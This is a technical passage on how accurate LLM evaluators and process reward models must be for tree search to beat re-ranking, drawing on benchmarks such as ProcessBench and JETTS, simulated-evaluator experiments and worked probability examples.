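For "no error", the score is the sum of log *p*ₜ⁺ over all the steps. The program chooses the position with the highest score. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the probabilities of "+" are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. An error at step 1 gets 0.10, one at step 2 gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, one at step 3 gets 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38, and "no error" gets 0.16. The program therefore chooses step 3, narrowly ahead of step 2.

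The researchers then trained the same model without any labels. During training, the original model scores about 13 solutions together, each with a proposed error position, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. The new evaluator learns to propose positions that make this joint score high. The joint score alone would favour giving every solution the same label, such as "no error", so the researchers added a penalty for uniform labels. After training, the evaluator judges one solution at a time.

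The table adds results for the same base model from Zheng and colleagues, who had it read the whole solution and write a critique.

| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted for "+" or "−" | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Trained without labels | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
| Prompted for one written critique | 63.3 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 39.4 |

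Training helped most on the harder problems, but the untrained model could do about as well if it read the whole solution and wrote out its reasoning. The low scores in the first row therefore reflect the difficulty of judging unfinished work quickly more than gaps in the model's knowledge. The comparison can't separate the effect of writing out the reasoning from the effect of seeing the later steps. The trained evaluator is more practical for search because it can judge unfinished solutions without writing anything out.

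The quick verdicts were often wrong about both flawed and flawless solutions. On Omni-MATH, the prompted model located the first error in 19% of flawed solutions and passed 44% of flawless ones. After training, these figures rose to 34% and 48%, so the evaluator still reported errors in more than half of the flawless solutions.

However, a better score on ProcessBench doesn't guarantee better choices. The same researchers had ten process reward models choose among eight finished answers from a small mathematics model. All ten averaged between 60.0% and 60.8% accuracy, while perfect choices would have given 69.1%. Math-Shepherd and the model trained on human labels both reached 60.4%, although their ProcessBench averages are 31.5 and 56.5. When Zhang and colleagues used the same two evaluators to guide a step-by-step search, the average accuracies were again similar, at 42.8% and 43.8%.

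An evaluator can choose well without knowing exactly where a bad candidate went wrong, because it only has to rank a good candidate above a bad one. An evaluator that locates errors well may still be a poor judge of how promising an unfinished solution is. We can therefore only find out how useful an evaluator's scores are by testing them inside a search.

### Judges inside a beam search

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*. Their benchmark, JETTS, covers ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters and eight generators with 6.7 to 72 billion. The judges re-ranked finished answers, guided a beam search, and wrote critiques for the generator to use in revising its answer. The tasks were mathematics, code and following instructions. The beam search used only mathematics and code, and treated each line of a solution or program as a step.

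In the (10,2)-beam search, the generator sampled ten first steps and the judge ranked them. The program kept the best five and sampled two continuations of each, which made ten candidates again. This repeated for at most ten levels, and then the judge picked the final answer. Nearly all the judges compared candidates in pairs. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, so a full search could take 450 comparisons before the final choice. The judge's prompt included a warning that the response might be unfinished and an instruction to consider "correctness and promise of leading to a correct final solution".

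Because the generators differ so much in ability, JETTS measures normalised helpfulness:

$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

Here *p*₍greedy₎ is the generator's accuracy when it always writes its most likely next token, and *p*₍oracle₎ is the accuracy with perfect choices. If a generator scores 60% by itself and perfect choices would give 80%, a judge that brings it to 63% has a helpfulness of 0.15. A negative value means the generator would have done better without search.

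| Evaluator | Re-ranking | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | not tested | 0.195 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 0.072 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

The only process reward model in the test achieved the best beam search result, though it is a tenth the size of the best judge. It was trained on mathematics but also helped with code. Every judge did better than random choice, so their scores for unfinished work contained information. But random choice is a weak baseline because it does worse than no search, and several of the smaller judges barely improved on no search or did worse.

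In mathematics, judges about a tenth the size of the generator made the results worse on average, and judges that were larger relative to the generator helped more. In code, judges made the results worse on average at every size ratio. Even in mathematics, the judges struggled to do better in beam search than in re-ranking, although beam search needed far more judging.

Comparing answers in pairs worked better than rating them one at a time on nearly every set of tasks. The single ratings were too lenient, and some judges gave all ten answers the same high mark. No judge's critiques led to revised answers that beat both the generator's unaided answer and simple re-ranking.

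JETTS did not test an ordinary prompted model in beam search. All ten of its judges had been further trained for judging. The one plain instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, appeared only in the re-ranking test, where it did about as well as the generator's unaided answer. Judges of similar size did much better at instruction following and somewhat better at mathematics, but worse at code. Training a model to judge therefore doesn't help on every task, and the beam-search results can't be assumed to hold for a model without that training.

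### Finishing the solution before judging it

A rollout completes the partial solution, and the program uses the evaluator's score for the completed solution as the score for the latest step. The judges in JETTS were trained mostly on complete responses, so rollouts should have suited them.

In mathematics, rollouts helped seven of the ten judges and the process reward model, sometimes doubling or tripling their helpfulness, and slightly hurt the other three judges. In code, they helped five judges but hurt the other five and the process reward model. Judges that were good at re-ranking tended to benefit from rollouts, while weaker ones did better with unfinished solutions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak judges may find unfinished solutions easier to evaluate because they are shorter, even though they are less like what the judges saw in training.

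Zhang and colleagues measured the disadvantage of judging unfinished solutions with their own evaluator, which had learned to read later steps. At each step of the search, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed eight candidates and the program kept the best one.

| Use of the evaluator | Later steps | Tokens per problem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking eight answers | hidden | 140,442 | 47.8% |
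| Re-ranking eight answers | shown | 162,755 | 50.0% |
| Step-by-step search | none written | 152,327 | 48.6% |
| Step-by-step search | rollout for each candidate | 261,532 | 55.0% |

Reading the later steps takes little computation in re-ranking, where they already exist, but during search the generator has to write them. These rollouts took 72% more tokens and raised accuracy by 6.4 points. Without them, the search was only slightly better than a majority vote over eight answers, which uses no evaluator and reached 48.0%. The averages give equal weight to six sets of problems, some very small. On one set of 40 competition problems, the search with rollouts solved 85%, against 70% for the next-best evaluator, and that set alone accounts for 2.5 points of the search's 5.6-point average lead.

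The extra computation grows with the length of the solution. If every solution has ten steps and the program generates ten candidates at each level, an ordinary search generates 100 steps. Completing every candidate once brings the total to 550, because the early candidates still have most of the solution left to write.

A single rollout is also a noisy measure of how promising a partial solution is. If the generator can finish a partial solution correctly 30% of the time, one rollout will fail in 70% of cases and may make a good step look bad. With four rollouts, at least one succeeds 76% of the time, but they take four times as much compute. The evaluator must then recognise the successful one, which involves all the difficulties of judging finished answers.

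### When the evaluator can see what a step did

When an agent uses a website or a computer, its steps have effects that the evaluator can observe. After the agent clicks a link, for example, the evaluator can look at the new page instead of working out from text alone what the click would lead to.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a best-first search for such agents. The model proposes actions 20 times, and the program keeps the five most frequent. After the program carries out an action on a working copy of a website, a prompted model uses the task and screenshots of the pages visited so far to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely the agent is to succeed. The program averages this estimate over several written chains of reasoning.

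The search stops when a score passes a threshold or when it has examined 20 pages, and then returns to the best page found. Until the program visits a new page, it gives that page the score of the page that led to it, because scoring each new page immediately would require more moving back and forth between pages.

On the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% with a limit of five actions. Without search, GPT-4o reached 19.8% even with 30 actions. Search raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's rate from 7.6% to 16.7%. On WebArena, a related set of tasks, GPT-4o reached 19.2% with search, a relative gain of 28%, though the better-designed agent AgentOccam had already reached 43.1% without it. These 2024 results measure the whole search, including the extra actions it tries, so they don't isolate how good the evaluator's scores were.

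The evaluator still had to estimate whether the rest of the task would work, since a page shows only where the agent is. It also couldn't see some of the site's state, such as its database. *ExACT* (2024) uses the same kind of prompted estimate for web agents, and adds a version in which several models debate before settling on a value. An agent can easily backtrack on a copy of a website, but on a real one it can't always undo a purchase or a message.

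Even when the effects of each action are visible, it is hard to tell which one was the mistake. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, when prompted directly with records of agents' runs, identified the earliest wrong step in 28.0% of cases on average. Their own 14-billion-parameter evaluator reached 54.0%, although it was trained only on mathematics. A search program can work without identifying the mistake, because it can return to an earlier page if the current one looks like a dead end.

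## How accurate the evaluator must be for tree search to pay

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and only one branch leads to it. If the search keeps that branch with probability 0.9 at each step, the branch survives all ten steps 35% of the time. With a probability of 0.99, it survives 90% of the time.

How often the branch survives a step depends on the width of the beam as well as on the evaluator. Suppose every level offers one right candidate and nine wrong ones, and the evaluator scores the right one above any given wrong one with probability *a*. If these comparisons are independent, a beam that keeps *k* candidates loses the right one only when *k* or more wrong ones outscore it, so

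$$P(\text{keep}) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{9}{i}(1-a)^i\,a^{9-i}$$

| Candidates kept | One level, *a* = 0.8 | Ten levels, *a* = 0.8 | One level, *a* = 0.9 | Ten levels, *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | under 0.01% | 39% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 44% | 0.02% | 77% | 8% |
| 3 | 74% | 5% | 95% | 58% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 99.9% | 99% |

On these assumptions, a fairly poor evaluator is good enough if the beam is wide. But the comparisons are unlikely to be independent, since a correct step that looks odd may score below all the alternatives. In the extreme case, the evaluator ranks the correct step first 90% of the time and last the other 10%. It is still 90% accurate on pairs, but widening the beam doesn't help until its width reaches ten. With any narrower beam, the correct branch again survives ten steps only 35% of the time.

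Using more evaluators may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of MATH problems were judged correct by at least six of eight language models.

Even errors too small to change most rankings can build up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) gives an example in which a generator writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and the goal is a string without *c*. The program picks each letter with a probability proportional to the evaluator's score. If the evaluator overrates strings ending in *a* by 10%, the program picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In 100 letters this adds about 2.4 *a*'s, less than the usual random variation of 5. In 10,000 letters it adds about 238, when the usual variation is 50. Every string still avoids *c*, so all the solutions are correct, but those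 with more *a*'s appear too often.

In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the evaluator's score lags one step behind, so it can't help choose the newest step but does show whether the previous one was good. A program that only moves forward can't use that information, so they let the program erase its newest step with a probability that depends on the scores. They prove that, for a broad class of evaluator errors, the results then don't get worse as the text gets longer.

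### A simulated evaluator

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate an evaluator must be for tree search to beat re-ranking. They used CodeLlama-13B-Instruct, an open code-writing model, as the generator throughout. It wrote SQL database queries for 400 questions from the Spider dataset and 300 from the harder Bird dataset, and Python code for 500 GSM8K problems.

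Re-ranking used five complete solutions per question. The tree search treated a clause of SQL or a line of Python as a step. It repeatedly extended the highest-scoring partial solution, completed each new step with rollouts, and gave the step the score of its best rollout. It stopped as soon as it had a complete solution. A third method had the generator revise its own code.

Scoring unfinished code directly would have been faster, but language models struggled with it in a preliminary trial, so the evaluator judged only finished code.

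To control accuracy, Chen, White and colleagues first used a simulated evaluator that knew the reference answer. It calculated a true score *s*, then returned *s* with probability *q* and 1 − *s* otherwise. For GSM8K, *s* was either 1 or 0. For SQL, a query got partial credit when the first rows of its result overlapped with those of the correct result. Inverting a score of 0.43 gives 0.57, so an error on a half-right query changed its score little.

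All three methods improved as *q* rose. On the database questions, each needed a *q* of about 0.8 to beat the generator's single most likely answer. Tree search did worst of the three when *q* was 0.8 or lower, but it improved sharply at 0.9 and began to overtake the others.

Using the best rollout as a step's score may explain why tree search needs a better evaluator than re-ranking does. Suppose a hopeless step has five rollouts, all wrong. If the evaluator wrongly accepts each one with probability 0.2, at least one is accepted 67% of the time, and the step gets a top score. If the probability is 0.1, this happens 41% of the time.

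Even a perfect evaluator of finished code can't always guide the search. On Bird, the revision method solved 25 questions that tree search missed when both had a perfect evaluator. In 12 of them, tree search had chosen the wrong step from several with equal scores. This can happen early in the search, when no rollout has succeeded yet and every step scores zero.

### What 90% accuracy means

With right-or-wrong scores, a *q* of 0.9 means the simulated evaluator scores each solution correctly 90% of the time. When it scores a pair with one right and one wrong solution, three results are possible.

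| *q* | Right one scores higher | Tie | Wrong one scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 18% | 1% |

The evaluator scores the correct candidate higher with probability *q*², ties the two candidates with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and scores the wrong one higher with probability (1 − *q*)². If a coin toss settles each tie, it chooses correctly with probability *q*. If only a strictly higher score counts as correct, its accuracy is *q*². Chen, White and colleagues used this strict definition of discrimination accuracy for their real evaluators, and under it a simulated evaluator with a *q* of 0.9 is only 81% accurate.

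A real evaluator that scores steps by the probability of "Yes" rarely produces ties. If it is 90% accurate, it ranks nearly 10% of pairs in the wrong order, about ten times as many as the simulated evaluator, and these reversals do more harm than ties. The 90% threshold is therefore only a rough guide to how accurate a real evaluator must be.

Choosing from a longer list is also harder than accuracy on pairs suggests. If one of five solutions is right, the simulated evaluator, again breaking ties at random, chooses it 75% of the time with a *q* of 0.9 and 55% of the time with a *q* of 0.8.

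Evaluators with the same accuracy can also differ in usefulness because they make different kinds of error. Suppose one accepts 95% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, while another accepts 65% and 5%. If ties count as half, both are 80% accurate on pairs. Iyengar gives the success rate of re-ranking with *N* samples, when the program returns a random accepted answer, as

$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = \tau p + \varphi(1-p)$$

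For a generator that is right 20% of the time, the success rate approaches 40% with the lenient evaluator and 76% with the strict one as the number of samples grows. With five samples, the rates are 39% and 46%. The strict evaluator's rate is still far below its limit because it often rejects all five samples.

Comparing answers to different problems can also inflate pairwise accuracy. On a set of software repair tasks, Iyengar found that a correct attempt outscored an incorrect one 79% of the time when pairs were drawn from all tasks, but 75% when both attempts were at the same task.

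### Real evaluators and the effect of running the code

Chen, White and colleagues then tested language models as evaluators, using the probability the model gave to "Yes" as the score. They measured accuracy on pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same question, where a random choice would score 50%. In some tests they also ran the code and used the result.

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
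|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 54.0% | 44.6% | 48.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained to judge | 69.7% | 62.1% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B, code run | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained to judge, code run | 88.5% | 85.1% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, code run | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

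CodeLlama-13B was no better than chance at judging its own Bird queries. In 25 of 50 sampled pairs that it had ranked wrongly, it preferred a query that would not run. Chen, White and colleagues therefore ran all the code and gave a score of zero to anything that failed. They also showed the evaluator the results, limited to five rows for a database query.

On Bird, these changes raised CodeLlama-13B's accuracy from 49.4% to 79.6%. Rejecting code that failed to run accounted for 29.4 of the 30.2 points, and this check requires no judgement from the language model. The gain on GSM8K was 8.4 points, and most of it came from showing the evaluator the answer. Programs with wrong arithmetic usually run without an error, so a check for failures catches few of them.

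On both database sets, GPT-3.5-Turbo given the results of running the code was more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo without them. But most unfinished code can't run, so a search has to complete it with a rollout first.

### Tree search against re-ranking

The next table shows how many questions re-ranking and tree search answered correctly with each evaluator. Without search, the generator's most likely answer was right on 62.3% of Spider questions, 16.0% of Bird questions and 39.4% of GSM8K problems.

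| Evaluator | Spider: re-ranking | Spider: tree | Bird: re-ranking | Bird: tree | GSM8K: re-ranking | GSM8K: tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 57.5% | 55.5% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.3% | 56.2% | 18.0% | 14.0% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained | 61.5% | 56.0% | 14.3% | 13.0% | – | – |
| CodeLlama-13B, code run | 65.5% | 62.5% | 21.0% | 22.7% | 42.8% | 46.0% |
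| GPT-3.5-Turbo, code run | 67.0% | 66.0% | 22.3% | 22.7% | 47.6% | 51.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained, code run | 70.3% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 21.7% | – | – |
| Perfect simulated evaluator | 71.0% | 76.2% | 27.0% | 29.3% | 64.1% | 73.0% |

When evaluators were not given the results of running the code, all of them made Spider answers worse than using no search. When they were given those results, tree search and re-ranking both did at least slightly better than no search, but tree search was not reliably better than re-ranking.

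When given code results, GPT-3.5-Turbo was at the supposed threshold, with an accuracy of 90.0% on Spider and 89.2% on Bird. Yet tree search scored one point lower than re-ranking on Spider and only 0.4 points higher on Bird. So an accuracy of about 90% on a fixed set of pairs was not enough for tree search to clearly beat re-ranking. This may be because the pairs came from the generator's complete samples, while tree search keeps producing new code that the evaluator may misjudge.

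Re-ranking also left little room for improvement on Spider. With the trained evaluator, it reached 70.3%, close to the 71.0% that always choosing the best of five samples would give. Tree search can do better only by finding solutions that those samples miss. Even with a perfect evaluator, it added only 5.2 points on Spider and 2.3 on Bird. Of its three gains with a perfect evaluator, only the one on Spider was statistically significant.

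The GSM8K results are not directly comparable, because tree search was so slow that Chen, White and colleagues ran it on only 100 of the 500 problems. On those 100, they found no significant difference between tree search and re-ranking. Their test, McNemar's, considers only the problems that one method solves and the other doesn't. If tree search had solved every problem that re-ranking did and five more, the p-value would still have been 0.06, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a five-point improvement.

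Tree search also took far longer than re-ranking. On Bird, with CodeLlama-13B as the evaluator, it averaged 296 seconds per question, against 17 for re-ranking, mostly because of the rollouts. Running the code eliminated failed solutions quickly, which cut the average for tree search with GPT-3.5-Turbo from 405 to 263 seconds, still about 15 times as long as re-ranking.

Chen, White and colleagues also examined the 61 questions that re-ranking answered correctly and tree search did not when both used the best evaluator for each task. In 35 of them, the evaluator had scored wrong code above correct code. In the other 26, the search had stopped before it found a correct solution. A better evaluator might not have helped with those 26, and searching for longer would have made tree search even slower.

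These comparisons left out GPT-4-Turbo because of its cost, although its 93.8% accuracy on GSM8K was the only result without code execution that passed the threshold. When GPT-4-Turbo scored the generator's samples for each GSM8K problem, its top choice was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 46.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. This suggests that replacing GPT-3.5-Turbo with GPT-4-Turbo as the evaluator would have improved re-ranking by about 13 points, far more than tree search gained with any real evaluator.

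However, GPT-4 solved 86% of GSM8K problems by itself in earlier experiments by Yao and colleagues. A model that can judge this task well enough for tree search may make the weaker generator unnecessary.

### When the generator is the limit

These experiments used only one generator, with 13 billion parameters. Chen, Wang and colleagues, a separate group at LMU Munich, raised this objection in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* and varied both the generator and the evaluator. Their tasks were the Game of 24 and Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle in which each of three characters either always lies or always tells the truth.

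The Game of 24 search, like that of Yao and colleagues, used three labels per step and kept five partial solutions per level. A filter first removed obviously invalid steps, such as those that listed the wrong remaining numbers, so the evaluator mostly had to judge how promising the steps that were left were. The search returned up to five answers per puzzle, and the success rate is the average share of these answers that were correct.

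| Generator | Method | Game of 24 | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | direct answer | 2.3% | 17.6% |
| 8B | chain of thought | 1.6% | 17.7% |
| 8B | tree search, 2B evaluator | 0.2% | not tested |
| 8B | tree search, 8B evaluator | 1.3% | 20.5% |
| 8B | tree search, 70B evaluator | 1.9% | 21.3% |
| 70B | direct answer | 3.5% | 39.9% |
| 70B | chain of thought | 10.4% | 40.4% |
| 70B | tree search, 2B evaluator | 10.8% | not tested |
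| 70B | tree search, 8B evaluator | 33.4% | 52.0% |
| 70B | tree search, 70B evaluator | 33.8% | 52.0% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested a 2B Gemma model and Llama models that included 8B and 70B versions. In the Game of 24, with the 70B generator, replacing the 8B evaluator with the 70B one raised success by only 0.4 points. With the 70B evaluator, replacing the 8B generator with the 70B one raised success from 1.9% to 33.8%. The researchers conclude that larger models are better mainly at generating steps, and they recommend pairing a large generator with a small evaluator.

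This advice has a limit, because an evaluator can be too weak to be useful even if improving it beyond a certain point makes little difference. With the 2B evaluator, tree search by the 70B generator was hardly better than a single chain, while the 8B evaluator tripled the success rate.

The 8B generator had two weaknesses. In the first two levels of the Game of 24, fewer than a quarter of any generator's candidate steps could still lead to 24, and smaller models produced fewer of these viable steps. If one candidate in twenty is viable, a list of ten has only a 40% chance of containing at least one. Small models also often failed at the end, copying an example from the prompt instead of combining their three calculations into one expression. An ordinary program could combine the calculations, so the 8B generator's results may understate how well it searched.

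A simple calculation reconciles the two studies. Suppose a puzzle takes three levels of search, and at each level the generator produces a viable step with probability *g* and the search keeps it with probability *e*. The search then succeeds with probability (*ge*)³.

| | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.9 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak generator, *g* = 0.4 | 0.8% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| Strong generator, *g* = 0.95 | 10.7% | 62.5% | 85.7% |

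A more accurate evaluator helps the strong generator a lot until it keeps nearly every viable step, but even a perfect evaluator does little for the weak generator. The similar results for the 8B and 70B evaluators suggest that, with a beam of five, both kept viable steps about equally often.

A wide beam also lowers the accuracy needed. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested a simulated evaluator that has a fixed probability of filling each place in the beam with a viable step. If that probability is 0.4 and the beam has five places, at least one viable step remains 92% of the time, as long as the generator has supplied enough of them. The chance of this happening at all three levels of a three-level search is 78%. This 40% is not comparable with 40% accuracy on pairs, which would be worse than chance.

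The two groups also compared tree search with different baselines. The Munich group used direct answers and single chains, not re-ranking. Single chains do badly at the Game of 24, so tree search has more room to improve on them there. On Knights and Knaves, where single chains do better, tree search with a simulated evaluator beat them only when the evaluator was highly accurate.

### Tests with newer models

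*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several methods on 23 sets of mathematics and science problems, using a stronger generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and a process reward model from the same family.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over eight answers | 71.4% | 82 |
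| Re-ranking eight answers | 72.7% | 82 |
| Step-by-step search, one kept from six | 71.6% | 56 |
| Beam search, four kept | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

At least one of eight answers was correct for 79.8% of problems, so a better evaluator could have raised re-ranking's accuracy by up to seven points. Beam search used two and a half times as many tokens as re-ranking, and Monte Carlo tree search used eleven times as many, with no gain in average accuracy. Best-first search reached a final answer only 53% of the time.

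Monte Carlo tree search's average is greatly lowered by its score on MMLU-STEM, a set of science questions, where it got 31.7% against 74.0% for re-ranking. Without that set, tree search averaged 73.0% and re-ranking 72.6%. Tree search also did better by 10 points on each of two sets of hard competition problems, but each set has only 30 problems, so the difference is three problems per set. The overall result is therefore closer to a tie than to a loss for tree search, though tree search used more compute.

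The evaluator's scores correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues conclude that relying on the less reliable early scores hurts tree search. Monte Carlo tree search avoids this problem by scoring only completed rollouts, which also accounts for much of the compute it uses.

In the JETTS experiments, beam search likewise had little advantage over re-ranking. The 2026 search by Zhang and colleagues beat re-ranking, but its evaluator had access to later steps from rollouts.

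A prompted evaluator can also help, as it did in the Wikipedia searches by Li, Deng and colleagues. It could use the result of each lookup, much as the evaluators for code could use the results of running it. However, the researchers compared tree search with majority vote, and re-ranking with the same evaluator might have achieved some of the same improvement.

*Rethinking Agentic Workflows* (2025) reports tests of o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o on database queries. Adding a verification stage gave the most reliable improvements, while sampling several queries in parallel gave moderate improvements but slightly hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results suggest that checking is important, but the tests did not compare it with tree search.

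None of these newer experiments varied an evaluator's accuracy in a controlled way, so the 90% figure still rests on the 2024 simulation with CodeLlama-13B. They support the broader finding that tree search needs more accurate scores than re-ranking does to justify its extra computation. They also suggest that the required accuracy depends on the beam width, the generator and whether the evaluator is given the results of a step.

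Better models don't necessarily reach the accuracy that tree search needs, because they are also given harder tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked at most 78.3% of pairs correctly in the Terminal-Bench tests by Kwok and colleagues. GPT-4-Turbo had reached 93.8% in 2024, but it was judging school mathematics solutions from a much weaker generator.

### Spending the same computation on re-ranking

A fair comparison should give re-ranking as much computation as tree search. Suppose a generator is right 20% of the time, and the evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Iyengar's formula then gives re-ranking a success rate of 54% with five samples and 69% with twenty. In the 2024 experiments on Bird, tree search ran about 15 to 20 times as long as re-ranking, and in that time re-ranking could have drawn well over twenty samples.

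In this example, sampling more than twenty answers barely helps, because accuracy is already about 69%, which is also its limit. Tree search could still help by raising the share of finished answers that are right. If that share rose from 20% to 40% and the evaluator's error rates stayed the same, the limit would rise to 86%. But the error rates may change, since a search favours answers that the evaluator scores highly, including wrong ones.

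Tree search also needs a minimum amount of computation before it returns anything. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of Monte Carlo tree search with two small Llama models on MATH500. The 8B model produced no complete answer to 74% of the problems with a budget of 3,000 tokens per problem, and to 31% with 10,000 tokens. On the shorter GSM8K problems, those figures were 33% and 1%.

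The same study also tested a search that uses less compute and merges similar branches. With a budget of 3,000 tokens, it produced an answer to 67% of the MATH500 problems, but it used only about 2,000 tokens however large the budget was. It often had nothing left to extend because it permanently discards the branches it merges. This pruning can lose the right branch even if the evaluator never misjudges it.

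Where scores are only weakly related to correctness, Wei and colleagues recommend re-ranking or a small majority vote instead of tree search. A developer can test this relationship before building a search. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that an estimate from one round of judging predicted how much an evaluator would improve a generator's results when the generator retried until the evaluator accepted an answer. Across 144 pairings of generators and evaluators, the prediction was better for ten attempts than for three. The paper tested this only on finished answers, so a tree search that scores unfinished ones would need a separate test.

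## Why a larger search can give worse results

A tree search can grow by proposing more candidates at each step, keeping more branches or trying each branch more often. This would not lower accuracy if the evaluator always identified the partial solutions that could still succeed, but with an imperfect evaluator, accuracy can level off and then fall as the search grows. Accuracy can also keep rising, but so slowly that repeated sampling, which draws complete answers independently, overtakes tree search.

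### Losing every correct path

Suppose a generator proposes eight first steps, two of which can lead to the right answer, and a beam search keeps the two that the evaluator scores highest. Both good steps use an unusual method, and the evaluator gives them low scores. The search discards them and extends two others. Every later step builds on a bad start, so extra computation only produces more wrong solutions.

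Repeated sampling avoids this failure because every sample starts again from the original problem. In the table below, the search loses every correct path on 30% of problems, and on the rest each finished solution has a 40% chance of being right. With repeated sampling, each solution has a 10% chance of being right on every problem. The figures show coverage, calculated as if the solutions were independent.

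| Finished solutions | Search | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 10% |
| 4 | 61% | 34% |
| 16 | 70% | 81% |
| 32 | 70% | 97% |

The search starts well ahead but can never pass 70%. A wider beam would raise that limit by keeping the good steps on more problems, as long as the evaluator doesn't rank those steps near the bottom.

### Choosing inflated scores

False acceptance harms a search because the search picks the step with the highest score. Suppose 20% of a generator's steps are right. The evaluator gives every right step 0.7 and 95% of wrong steps 0.4, but the other 5% of wrong steps contain a persuasive mistake and get 0.9. This evaluator ranks a right step above a wrong one 95% of the time, which is better than the 90% suggested by the simulation with CodeLlama.

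If the program keeps only the top candidate out of *N*, that candidate is a right step when the list contains at least one right step and no persuasive mistake. The probability of this is 0.96ᴺ − 0.76ᴺ.

| Candidates | At least one is right | Top-scored one is right | Average top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 59% | 52% | 0.63 |
| 8 | 83% | 61% | 0.72 |
| 20 | 99% | 44% | 0.81 |
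| 40 | over 99.9% | 20% | 0.86 |

Adding candidates, up to about eight, mainly raises the chance that at least one is a correct step. Beyond that, the main effect is a greater chance of including a wrong step that the evaluator scores highly. The program does no better with 40 candidates than with one. The average score of the step it chooses rises over that whole range, however, so the search would seem to be improving to anyone who looked only at the scores.

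Random errors also inflate the winning score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, in systems that test several changes to themselves and adopt the best-scoring one. On average, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where *h*² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. If half the variation is noise, the excess is 0.28 standard deviations with two candidates, 0.77 with ten and 1.25 with a hundred.

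In that model, however, the winner's true quality also rises with the number of candidates. Picking the top score from a larger independent sample can't reduce accuracy as long as a higher score always means a higher chance of being right. More candidates make the choice worse only if the steps with the highest scores are less likely to be right than those scored just below them, as in the example above, where a score of 0.7 always means a right step and 0.9 always means a wrong one. Systematic errors like this are therefore more dangerous to a large search than random noise.

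Random noise can still do harm if the extra candidates are mostly bad. This could happen when a program removes duplicates, so that the few good steps are already on the list and most new ones are wrong. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove a lower bound on the probability that a step which can no longer succeed gets the top score:

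$$\Phi\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{R}\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{W}\right]$$

Here *R* is the number of good candidates, which can still succeed, and *W* is the number of bad ones, which can't. Γ is the largest lead any good candidate has over any bad one before noise, σ is now the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bound holds for any cutoff λ. The first factor is the probability that the noise on every good candidate is below λ. The second is the probability that at least one bad candidate has enough positive noise to beat them despite a lead of Γ.

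With one good candidate, a lead of two standard deviations and λ set to zero, the bound is 7% for seven bad candidates and 25% for 31. A program that keeps only the top candidate faces this risk at every step, so the total risk grows with the length of the solution. A beam of five loses every good candidate only if at least five bad ones outscore all of them at the same step, which is less likely but still possible.

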